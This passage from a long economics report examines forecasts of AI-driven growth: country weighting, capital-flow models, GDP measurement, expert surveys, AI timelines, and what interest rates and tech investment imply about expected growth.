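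Hammond doubts that laws and institutions could cope with growth of 30% a year. China's fast growth started from a low income, and a rich country growing at the same rate would have to change far more in absolute terms. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time, and expects a faster rise to end sooner. A short burst could still make people much richer by 2050. Five years of 15% growth would double output per person.

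## From the leading economies to a measured world average

Most growth models describe the United States or treat the world as a single economy. If AI speeds up growth in a few countries first, world growth depends on the size of that speedup, those countries' share of world output, and growth elsewhere. The measured figure also depends on how statisticians add up the output of products whose prices are collapsing.

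### Weighting countries by output

World growth is the average of national growth rates, weighted by each country's share of world output. Suppose economies with 35% of output grow by 15% a year per person, the rest grow by 2.5%, and population is constant everywhere. World output per person then grows by

0.35 × 15% + 0.65 × 2.5% = 6.9%

The leaders' share of output rises every year, so the average moves towards their growth rate even if no country's own rate changes.

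| Years from the start | Leaders' share of output | World growth per person | World income as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 6.9% | 1 |
| 5 | 49% | 8.6% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 63% | 10.4% | 2.2 |
| 15 | 75% | 11.9% | 3.8 |
| 24 | 89% | 13.7% | 11 |

World growth averages 10.6% a year over the 24 years, and would still average 10.4% if the other countries did not grow at all. When the leading economies grow this fast, growth elsewhere barely affects the world average.

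Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026), in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, put the United States and Western Europe at about a third of world output in 2017 but only 11% of world population. If these were the leading economies, average world income would rise about elevenfold, but income would rise by only 80% for the nearly nine in ten people who live elsewhere.

Uneven population growth slightly lowers average world growth per person. Sub-Saharan Africa had 10% of the world's people in 2017 and 2% of its output, and its population is growing about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than the world's. This shift towards a poorer region lowers it by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year, even if growth per person stays the same in every country.

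### Which exchange rates

The leaders' share of world output depends on the exchange rates used. The US share is 16% in Benzell and colleagues' data, which evidently use purchasing power parity (PPP), and 25% in *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), which evidently uses market rates. The table applies the same growth rates as before, 15% and 2.5%, to different groups of leaders.

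| Leaders | Share at PPP | World growth at PPP | Share at market rates | World growth at market rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16% | 4.6% | 25% | 5.6% |
| United States and China | 33% | 6.6% | 42% | 7.7% |
| Advanced economies, roughly | 46% | 8.2% | 61% | 10.1% |

PPP rates currently make world growth look faster, because poorer countries are growing faster. The IMF expects total output in 2026 to grow by 2.1% in advanced economies and by 3.1% in the world as a whole (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). In an AI boom led by rich countries, PPP rates would give the lower figure for world growth.

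Market exchange rates could also change during the boom. Cerutti and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity a lot in services that are rarely traded between countries, such as education and healthcare. Those services would become cheaper in the United States relative to other countries, and the dollar would lose some of its real value. Using the new exchange rates would then give US growth less weight in the world average.

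Growth is already becoming more concentrated. In the IMF's October forecast, 32 economies account for 95% of world growth, down from 54 in April, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). AI is only part of the reason, since war in the Middle East has also hurt countries that import energy.

### Giving every country the same growth

The easiest way to get a world forecast is to assume every country follows the same path. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) turns several published estimates into paths for world GDP per person. The paths start from the trend since 1950, which is growth of 2.07% a year. The last column shows what the paper's rules imply for 2050.

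| Origin of the estimate | Growth of world GDP per person | Income in 2050 as a multiple of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | 2.07% a year | 1.7 |
| Acemoglu | 2.19% a year | 1.7 |
| Goldman Sachs | 2.74% for ten years, then 2.07% | 1.8 |
| Korinek and Suh | rises evenly to 18% by 2045, then stays there | 15 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* | 15% in 2027, 30% from 2028 | 490 |

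Only the Goldman Sachs estimate, a 7% rise in GDP over ten years, was originally for the whole world. Acemoglu's covers the United States, and Korinek and Suh's model starts from growth like that of an advanced economy. The 15-fold rise also depends on growth speeding up evenly. If growth stayed at its trend until 2045 and then jumped to 18%, income in 2050 would be only 3.4 times its 2025 level.

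The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) makes a similar simplification. In its baseline, total factor productivity (TFP) grows by 0.8% a year worldwide. AI adds 0.6 percentage points to that rate in one scenario and 1 point in another. In the third, TFP grows by 2.7% a year, which would repeat the best decade on record across economies. If the world's potential growth would otherwise be 2.2% a year, total GDP would grow by about 2.8%, 3.2% and 4.1% a year in the three scenarios. With population growing by 0.7% a year, GDP per person would grow by about 2.1%, 2.5% and 3.4%.

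The World Bank treats these figures as upper bounds because they assume equal gains in rich and poor countries. If countries with 40% of world output gained only half as much as the rest, the 1-point boost would shrink to 0.8 points.

### When capital moves to the leaders

Poorer countries could also lose output because of AI. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (Benzell and Ye, 2024) models 17 regions with 99% of the world's people. In its main scenario, technological change is ten times as fast as usual, raising capital's share of US income from 34% to 60% by 2060. This is well short of human-level AI, since workers still earn 40% of income. US GDP in 2050 is 71% higher than it would otherwise be (75% elsewhere in the report), but world GDP is almost unchanged.

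In Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye's newer version, capital's share reaches 60% by 2050 and the pattern is the same. The growth rates below combine its GDP and population figures.

| | Growth per person, 2017–2050, usual pace | Growth per person, 2017–2050, tenfold pace | Difference in GDP in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.2% | 4.2% | +90% |
| China | 3.9% | 3.3% | −17% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 1.9% | 1.3% | −20% |
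| World | 2.3% | 2.4% | +2% |

By 2050 the United States produces $41.5 trillion a year more than at the usual pace of change, in 2017 prices. The rest of the world produces $35 trillion less, even though Western Europe and Japan also gain. This happens in four steps:

1. Each year, companies choose between their region's 2017 production method and a new one that uses more capital and less labour.
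2. The new method pays where wages are high and capital is plentiful. The United States adopts it immediately and China in 2042. India, Brazil and Africa do not adopt it this century.
3. Companies that adopt it need much more capital. Investors can move their money freely, so they take some of it out of regions that still use the old method.
4. The world does not save enough to meet the extra demand. People who expect to be richer later spend more now, and the return on capital in 2050 is 7.4% instead of 2.8%.

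In the model, most of the 90% gain comes from extra capital. Raising capital's share in the US production method from 34% to 60% with 2017 inputs would increase output by only about 8%. With inputs unchanged, each one-percentage-point rise in the share increases US output by 0.3%. In a country with half as much capital per worker, the same one-point rise would lower output by about 0.4%, because the new method relies more heavily on the input the country has less of.

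*Simulating Endogenous Global Automation* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2021) found a milder version of this effect with automation at its historical pace. In the simulation, Mexico's output in 2050 is 3.6% lower than it would be without automation, because 9.2% less capital can operate there profitably. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, an IMF working paper by Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), also finds that poorer economies adopt AI later and at first grow more slowly as capital becomes more expensive.

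Current investment is consistent with this mechanism. Kurtenbach reports that the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imported chips and other AI equipment. The World Bank puts low-income countries' share of data-centre capacity at less than 0.1%. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), the steadier foreign investment linked to AI goes mainly to China, India, Korea and a few smaller hubs. This evidence doesn't show that other countries have lost capital they would otherwise have had.

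### What the result depends on

World output stays flat in this model only if capital moves freely and saving does not rise much. Korinek and Suh assume much higher saving, with households saving 56% of output. Real households would probably save an amount between these two.

The model also treats AI as ordinary capital with an ordinary price, which seems to be its weakest assumption. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the price of using some frontier AI models has fallen by more than 99%. Low wages are a good reason to put off buying robots, but a program that costs $500 a year is worth using in place of a worker who earns $3,000 as well as one who earns $60,000.

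The main scenario includes no extra productivity growth from better AI. When Benzell and Ye add 0.7 percentage points a year for regions that adopt the technology, US GDP in 2100 roughly doubles again. They also say that world GDP would eventually grow very rapidly if capital's share rose to 90% or more, but that regions such as Mexico and sub-Saharan Africa would at first lose so much capital that they could not afford their planned welfare payments. The flat world figure therefore applies to partial automation while capital is scarce, and doesn't contradict models in which machines replace nearly all workers.

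### International estimates for today's AI

Cerutti and colleagues find that every region gains. They calculate each region's productivity gain over ten years as

benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness, relative to the benchmark country) × access

Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could affect strongly, and preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a country can get the chips and data it needs. In work that countries do not trade, 67% of US jobs are highly exposed, and 47% of those in low-income countries are. Preparedness is 0.77 in the United States and 0.35 in low-income countries. With both exposure and preparedness lower, low-income countries' productivity gain in this work is about a third of the US gain.

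With large productivity gains, GDP after ten years is 5.4% higher in the United States, 3.5% higher in China, 2.7% higher in low-income countries and nearly 4% higher worldwide. With small gains, it is 1.8% higher in the United States, 1.2% in China, 0.9% in low-income countries and 1.3% worldwide. These gains add about 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year to world growth. If export controls halved access for poorer countries other than China, their GDP gain would be about 1 percentage point smaller.

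The IMF's January 2026 update gave a wider range of 0.1 to 0.8 points a year in the medium term, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, by Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, uses data on 16 industries in 56 economies and also predicts that advanced economies will gain more in the short run.

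Cerutti and colleagues' IMF model and Benzell's model differ on whether poorer countries gain or lose, partly because capital flows in opposite directions. In Benzell's model, it pours into the United States. In the IMF model, weaker currencies raise rich countries' exports by more than AI raises their investment, so on balance these countries lend more abroad. Productivity in the IMF model also rises everywhere from the start, because no region has to wait until the technology becomes profitable.

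The IMF's version seems more realistic for chatbots and similar software. Middle-income countries already account for 40% of ChatGPT use, according to the World Bank, though low-income countries account for less than 1%. Benzell's version is more relevant to a boom that requires enormous investment in machines.

### How chained indices record a boom

To measure growth in real GDP, statisticians combine the growth of different products, such as haircuts and computers, weighting each by its share of spending. In a chained index, they update these weights every year, calculate growth from one year to the next, and multiply the yearly results together. The United States uses a version that averages two calculations, one with the earlier year's prices and one with the later year's.

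Suppose an economy initially spends half its income on products made by AI and half on services provided by people. The amount of AI-made products doubles every year, while the amount of human services stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, the relative price of AI-made products falls by 75% a year, and people spend a shrinking share of their income on them.

| Year | Amount of AI-made products | Their share of spending | Real growth at year 0 prices | Real growth, chained |
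|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | | |
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 34% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 67% | 22% |
| 3 | 8 | 11% | 80% | 13% |
| 4 | 16 | 6% | 89% | 7% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 94% | 4% |

After five years, output is 16.5 times its initial level at year 0 prices, but only about twice that level in the chained index. The chained figure is the better guide to living standards because people value the 32nd unit of a good much less than the first. The chained figure also reflects the same bottleneck that slows growth when tasks complement each other.

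Measured growth can stay fast even when some goods become nearly free. With an elasticity of 1, AI-made products would keep half of all spending and chained growth would stay at 41% a year. But if some products double in quantity every year and the rest grow by 2%, measured growth can stay at 30% only if people keep spending about 36% of their money on the products that double. Models with a single product, such as the AK model, leave out shifts in spending between products, so they can forecast faster growth than statistical offices would record.

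### New products, free services and work at home

Falling prices count as growth only if statisticians recognise that the cheap product is the same as the expensive one. Suppose a household replaces a $300-a-year accountant with an AI program that does the same work for $20, and spends the $280 it saves on restaurant meals. If statisticians treat the program as the same service at a lower price, real output rises by $280. If they treat it as a different product, they record $300 less accounting, $20 more software and $280 more meals, which adds up to no growth.

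If the program were free, the household could spend the full $300 on meals, and statisticians would again record no growth. GDP leaves out the program because nobody pays for it.

GDP includes what people pay for new products but mostly leaves out how much better off those products make them. A cheap cure for a fatal disease might add very little to GDP, and could even reduce it if patients no longer needed expensive care.

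GDP also leaves out most unpaid work at home. It includes a household robot when someone buys it, but not the meals the robot cooks. This omission can also make GDP overstate growth. When parents start paying for childcare they used to provide themselves, GDP rises by the whole fee, even if the children get no more care than before.

These gaps could widen if AI replaces professional services that people now pay for.

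### GDP as a measure of an AI transition

GDP is still useful for judging some effects of AI. It largely determines how much a government can raise in taxes, and two centuries of estimates make it possible to tell whether growth is unusual.

GDP does not subtract the value of machines that wear out. In the GATE simulation, about 30% of AI chips wear out or become obsolete each year. An economy with chips worth half its GDP would have to spend 15% of GDP each year to replace the ones it lost, and all of that spending would count as output.

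GDP also counts output in the country where companies produce it, whoever owns the capital. Even at the usual pace of change, Benzell and colleagues project that Americans' assets in 2050 will be worth less than half of the capital in use in the United States. Part of the income from a US boom would therefore go to people in countries such as China, so the gap between the United States and China would look smaller in national income than in GDP.

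A high average can also hide small gains for most people. In Benzell and Ye's main scenario, average yearly labour income rises by $10,000 between 2022 and 2060 for the lowest-earning 76% of Americans, and by $350,000 for the top 4%.

O'Neill and colleagues object to growth as a goal for wealthy countries. They argue that economic activity is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, and that extra income does little for wellbeing once people's needs are met. Growth of 30% a year would make the environmental problem far more urgent. The wellbeing argument is much weaker in poor countries. In Benzell and colleagues' AI scenario, sub-Saharan Africa produces about $5,200 per person in 2050 instead of $6,600. At that level, the lost income would have paid for food, schools and medicine.

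## What experts, forecasters and financial markets expect

Instead of modelling AI, researchers can forecast growth by asking people what they expect, or infer expectations from interest rates and companies' spending. In the most detailed survey so far, the median economist expects the US economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. Interest rates are too low for investors to be confident of very fast growth, but investors could still think it has a fair chance.

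### Three scenarios for AI in 2030

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The AI experts worked at AI companies or studied AI policy at think tanks. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. Respondents spent about eight hours on the survey on average and explained their forecasts in writing.

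Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people:

- **Slow:** AI assists people. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and does half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI does almost all freelance software jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
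- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent. Robots can help in any home or factory.

The rapid scenario is close to human-level AI but covers most tasks rather than nearly all. It describes what AI can do, not how widely people use it, so respondents could still assume slow adoption or strict regulation.

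Economists gave the slow scenario an average probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

### Growth if progress is rapid

The survey asked about growth in total US GDP, averaged over five years. The table gives median forecasts for 2045 to 2049. The range runs from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile, so it represents a typical respondent's uncertainty. The last column assumes the US population will be growing by 0.3% a year.

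| Group | All scenarios | Rapid scenario | Range, rapid scenario | Rapid scenario, per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 3.2% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0% to 7.0% | 3.7% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% to 7.1% | 4.2% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3% to 9.3% | 5.0% |

Economists' forecast across all scenarios is equivalent to annual growth of about 2.2% per person, a little above the US trend of 1.9% since 1870. Rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to growth. By 2050, that would make the US economy $54.7 trillion, 25% larger than the $43.7 trillion in the economists' main forecast.

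Karger and colleagues describe growth this fast as substantial but not unprecedented, since total US growth averaged 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973. But the population grew by about 1.4% a year then, so growth per person was only about 2.6%. Even the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario implies faster growth per person than in the postwar boom.

No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth. When Karger and colleagues combine the individual forecasts for the rapid scenario, the estimated chance of growth above 10% a year in the late 2040s is about 5% among economists and about 10% among AI experts.

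Economists' main forecast is already higher than official ones. The two other long-term projections in the comparison put total US GDP growth at 1.3% and 1.6% a year in the late 2040s. In their first survey after the release of ChatGPT, professional forecasters lowered their forecast for US productivity growth to 1.3% a year, and they began to raise it only a year later, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026).

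The survey did not cover world growth. If only the United States gained the extra percentage point, world growth would rise by about 0.16 points at purchasing power parity or 0.25 points at market exchange rates. If every country gained it, world growth would rise by the full point.

The typical household would gain much less than the average. In the economists' rapid scenario, median household income rises from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050 after inflation, or 0.8% a year. Workers' share of national income falls from 55% to 45%, and the richest tenth of households own 80% of all wealth.

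### Why economists expect modest growth

The most common reason economists gave was slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. Others expected ageing, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the gain. Some also cited shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build data centres and power plants.

The Forecasting Research Institute led the study, and its summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), adds that several economists doubted that any developed economy could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. Some thought that very capable AI could lower GDP by causing war, social unrest or large numbers of people to leave work.

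The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. Some doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world, or that the United States would still exist.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect little extra growth by 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, when companies would have had 15 years or more to adopt AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Yet the economists' median growth forecast for the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% a year in 2025–2029 to 3.5% in 2045–2049. They also expect people to use generative AI in 24% of working hours in 2030 and 62% in 2050, so they seem to expect wide adoption to have a fairly small effect on output.

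A smaller workforce explains part of this. In the rapid scenario, economists expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, which would reduce the workforce by about 0.5% a year relative to the adult population. They therefore expect labour productivity to grow by 4.0% a year, faster than GDP.

### How far to trust the survey

The survey page displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that this may have pulled forecasts towards those rates. If respondents started from 2.4% and adjusted upwards, many may have adjusted too little. The size of this effect is hard to know without a comparison group that did not see the past rates.

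Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than the invited economists as a whole, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues gave some answers more weight to correct for differences in experience and region, which lowered the growth forecasts slightly. They could not correct for interest in AI, which may have made people more willing to spend eight hours on the questions.

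The combined distributions also stop at 10% growth, although some experts gave forecasts well above that. The cap does not affect the medians, but it means the distributions don't show how fast growth might be in the most extreme cases, which matters for an average. For example, a 5% chance of 30% growth instead of 3.5% would raise expected growth by 1.3 percentage points.

The scenarios also stop in 2030, so two people could agree on the rapid scenario and still imagine very different AI in 2045. Even so, most of the economists' disagreement seems to be about AI's economic effects, not how fast AI will improve. Another panel answered similar questions in February 2026 and gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were almost the same.

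### When human-level AI might arrive

In April and May 2026, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters predicted when AI would outperform a highly skilled professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A highly skilled professional is one who is better than 90% of the people in the occupation, and AI must outperform that professional on at least 90% of the occupation's tasks.

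The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' answers gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, but only roughly, since the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

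The definition excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person. AI that expensive would not replace many workers, so the economic effects could start later than these dates. But the panel may be underestimating the speed of progress. Experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. In November METR, which runs this test, reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time, on a newer and harder set.

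*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites two other forecasts. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The 50% date was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for general AI was about 2028 in March 2026. Four years earlier it was about 2060, so it could easily move again.

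The table shows how much these dates matter if income per person grows by 2% a year until AI arrives, and then by either 10% or 30% a year. The average growth rate from 2026 to 2050 is in brackets.

| AI arrives | Who gives this date | Income in 2050 if growth is then 10% | Income in 2050 if growth is then 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Metaculus, median | 8.5 times 2026 level (9.3%) | 334 times (27%) |
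| 2039 | Expert panel, 25% chance by then | 3.7 times (5.6%) | 23 times (14%) |
| 2047 | Superforecasters and AI researchers, median | 2.0 times (3.0%) | 3.3 times (5.1%) |
| 2050 | Expert panel, median | 1.6 times (2.0%) | 1.6 times (2.0%) |

If human-level AI arrives in 2047, even growth of 30% a year would have only three years to raise income by 2050. Moving the arrival date from 2047 to 2039 would raise income in 2050 by more than increasing growth after arrival from 10% to 30% a year.

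Forecasts of when AI will match people are much more common than forecasts of how it will then affect world output. Metaculus asks for the first year in which world GDP will be at least 30% above its highest earlier level. Only 144 people had answered by June 2026, compared with more than 1,900 for the site's main question on general AI, according to the July 2026 revision of Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 paper *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*

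The Forecasting Research Institute panel also compared AI's likely importance by 2040 with that of earlier developments. Experts gave a 35% chance that it would be comparable to electricity, 24% to agriculture and 11% to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave similar answers. US growth stayed close to its old trend after electricity arrived, but world growth became much faster after the first farming societies. The panel's answers therefore allow a considerable chance of very fast growth, though the speed-up after farming took thousands of years.

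### Interest rates and expected growth

People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. Lenders can then charge higher interest. In the simplest version of this theory, the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation, is

*r* = *p* + *c* × *g*

Here *g* is expected growth in spending per person, and *p* is impatience, the extra return people want just for waiting. The number *c* measures how fast an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If *c* is 1, an extra dollar is worth 1% less to someone who becomes 1% richer.

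If *p* is 1% and *c* is 1, expected growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%. If *c* is 2, the interest rates are 5% and 21%. The formula can also be used to estimate expected growth from an interest rate. In May 2026, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.7%, according to Wachter and Wachter. With *p* at 1%, that implies expected growth of 1.7% a year if *c* is 1 and about 0.9% if *c* is 2.

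In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply this theory to AI. They add that dangerous AI should also raise interest rates, because people who might not live to spend their savings have less reason to save. In the formula, a 1% chance each year that everyone will die adds about one percentage point to *p*. Long-term rates should therefore be high if investors expect AI to bring either riches or extinction.

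Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in January 2023, when the three economists first made the argument. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Anyone who believes markets are underestimating it could in principle profit, for example by betting that long-term bonds will fall in price. In the Mercatus Center's March 2026 interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

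The theory has some support. Chow and colleagues find that real interest rates tend to be higher in countries where people expect faster growth, and in countries that later grow faster. Earlier studies found a weak or even negative relationship, but many used shorter-term rates. The financial writer Matthew Klein notes that real rates rose during the US productivity boom of the 1990s, though they started well above today's level.

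### What a chance of fast growth does to interest rates

The formula treats future growth as certain, which makes interest rates seem more informative than they are. Suppose investors see an 80% chance of ordinary growth and a 20% chance that growth will average 10% a year for 30 years. The 30-year rate would be 2.7% if they were certain of ordinary growth and 11% if they were certain of the faster growth.

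In the fast case, people end up about 17 times as rich, so a dollar from a bond is worth very little to them. The bond's price today therefore depends almost entirely on the ordinary case, where a dollar is still valuable. Weighting the dollar's value in each case by the probability of that case gives an interest rate of about 3.4%, only 0.7 points above the ordinary rate. If growth in the fast case were 30% instead of 10%, the rate would still be only about 3.5%.

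Long-term rates are therefore almost no guide to whether fast growth would mean 10% or 30% a year. They are a better guide to its probability, since a 50% chance would raise the rate in this example to about 5%. A rate of 2.7% is fairly good evidence that investors put the chance of very fast growth over the next 30 years below 50%. It is much weaker evidence against a chance of 10% or 20%, because nobody knows to within half a percentage point what the rate would be without AI.

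Other forces move interest rates by far more than that. The natural rate of interest is the rate that balances the supply of savings with the demand for investment. *What Next for r\*?* (Rachel, 2025) finds that it fell by about 5 percentage points in advanced economies over half a century, mostly because the supply of savings increased. The real rate implied by professional forecasts has risen from 1.0% to about 1.7%, according to Econbrowser, but such a small rise has many possible causes.

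Officials at the US Federal Reserve have also debated how AI will affect the natural rate of interest (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026). Fed governor Michael Barr expects AI to raise interest rates because companies will need money to invest and households will save less if they expect higher wages. Rates would rise even if growth increased only modestly, so higher rates would not necessarily mean that investors expected explosive growth.

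Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different objection, that there is more than one kind of economic growth. A person with ten times as much of today's food and furniture would hardly value an extra dollar. But if growth brought new medicines or longer lives, extra money could remain valuable even to very rich people. In the formula, *c* would then be small, and fast growth would raise interest rates much less. This objection is strongest for growth that comes from new inventions.

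### Bond yields when new AI models come out

Changes in interest rates around AI news might be easier to interpret than the level of rates, because slow influences such as population ageing hardly change in a few weeks. Andrews and Farboodi examine US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took each release as a sign of faster growth, yields should have risen.

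Instead, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access, and lasted about six weeks afterwards. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too. Andrews and Farboodi found the same result in an earlier version of the study, which covered only releases from 2023 and 2024.

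To check whether the falls were due to chance, they repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. Falls this large over 15 trading days on either side of a release would be unlikely by chance, even allowing for the number of bonds they tested. The evidence was weaker over 30 days.

They also used Metaculus forecasts to separate good news about AI progress from bad. For 17 releases, the median forecast date for general AI moved closer, and yields fell clearly. For the other 13, it moved further away, and yields changed little. The falls therefore seem related to AI, and not just to other economic news at the time.

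With *c* at 2, the formula implies that the average release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or the end of scarcity) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the first reading adds up to a fall of 1.5 points in expected growth, which would be most of the ordinary growth rate. It is hard to believe that good news about AI made investors so pessimistic. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and consider three other explanations.

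Bond yields could fall even as AI raises total growth. One possible reason is that AI makes shareholders richer while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to lose income. Another is that wealthy people save much of what they gain from AI and put some of that money into bonds.

The third explanation is that AI makes government debt safer. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises US tax revenue much more than it raises spending. When growth slows, spending falls by only about eight cents for every dollar of lost revenue. They calculate that if investors fully accounted for an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year, US debt would be worth $1.3 trillion more and yields would be about 0.7 points lower.

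Across the 17 releases in the earlier version of the study, the yield on ten-year bonds fell by 0.09 points over 15 days. Kung, Lustig and Paron calculate that this corresponds to about 0.01 points of extra growth per release. The same kind of movement in bond prices can therefore mean slightly faster or noticeably slower growth, depending on the theory. Kung, Lustig and Paron's version also has a weakness, because insurance against a US default should have become cheaper if US debt had become safer, but Andrews and Farboodi find no clear change in the price of that insurance.

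Related work by the economist Daniel Björkegren found that bond yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. One possible explanation is that open models spread the gains from AI more widely. The bond market seems to react to AI, but no one can yet turn that reaction into a growth forecast.

### What companies' spending implies

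Technology companies are investing as if they expect AI to become far more valuable. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and they are on course for about $755 billion in 2026, equal to 2.4% of US GDP. Wachter and Wachter work out how much growth would justify this, in four steps:

1. They assume that the companies expect at least to break even.
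2. Investment on the scale planned up to 2027 then makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold.
3. They assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.
4. After that, they put the chance of a jump at 4% a year, based on the level of share prices.

If neither of the two extra jumps happens, AI adds about 5% to US GDP by 2030 and 30% by 2050. If both happen, it adds 58% by 2030 and about 200% by 2050. Over the 24 years from 2026, the 2050 gains amount to 1.1 or 4.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. That would raise US growth per person from its trend of 1.9% a year to about 3.0% or 6.7%.

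Even with this much growth, the safe interest rate in the model rises by only about half a percentage point. Investors expect to be richer, which pushes the rate up, but they are so unsure how much richer that they also want more safe assets, which pushes it down. The extra return they demand for holding shares rises by about 3 percentage points. Low interest rates are thus compatible with fairly high expected growth, as long as growth is very uncertain.

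The companies could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter compare the risk with the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies built far more capacity than customers needed. Each company may also be investing as if it will win most of the market, which cannot be true of all five. In either case, spending would overstate the growth to come. The 50% chances in the third step matter even more for 2050. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents maximum uncertainty about whether a jump will happen, rather than deriving it from investment data.

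## Why the forecasts differ, and how they compare with growth since 2020

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth range from less than 0.1 percentage points a year to 30% a year. Much of that gap comes from comparing unlike things, such as a ten-year average with the rate in a single year, or a prediction with a scenario. The rest comes from disagreement, partly about what AI will be able to do and partly about economics. World growth since 2020 has stayed close to its old trend, which contradicts a few of the fastest forecasts but leaves most of them untested.

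### The main forecasts side by side

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a single figure or range for each of 14 forecasts under the heading "annual excess growth", but not all of them measure that. Acemoglu's 0.07 points is extra growth in total factor productivity (TFP), while the 18% for Korinek and Suh and the 30% for Epoch AI's GATE model are total growth rates.

Forecasts that use the same figure for extra productivity growth can still differ on output. Goldman Sachs expects an extra 1.5 percentage points of labour productivity growth a year to raise output by about 15% in ten years. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements also assume 1.5 points of extra productivity growth, but they estimate a rise of almost 30%, partly because gains in one industry spread to others.

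The forecast by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek is listed as 2.8 points a year, but that figure applies only to the first ten years. The average over their 20-year projection is about 1.8 points. They assume that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive. Cognitive work is about 60% of the economy, so output rises by 18% over ten years. Faster innovation permanently adds another point a year.

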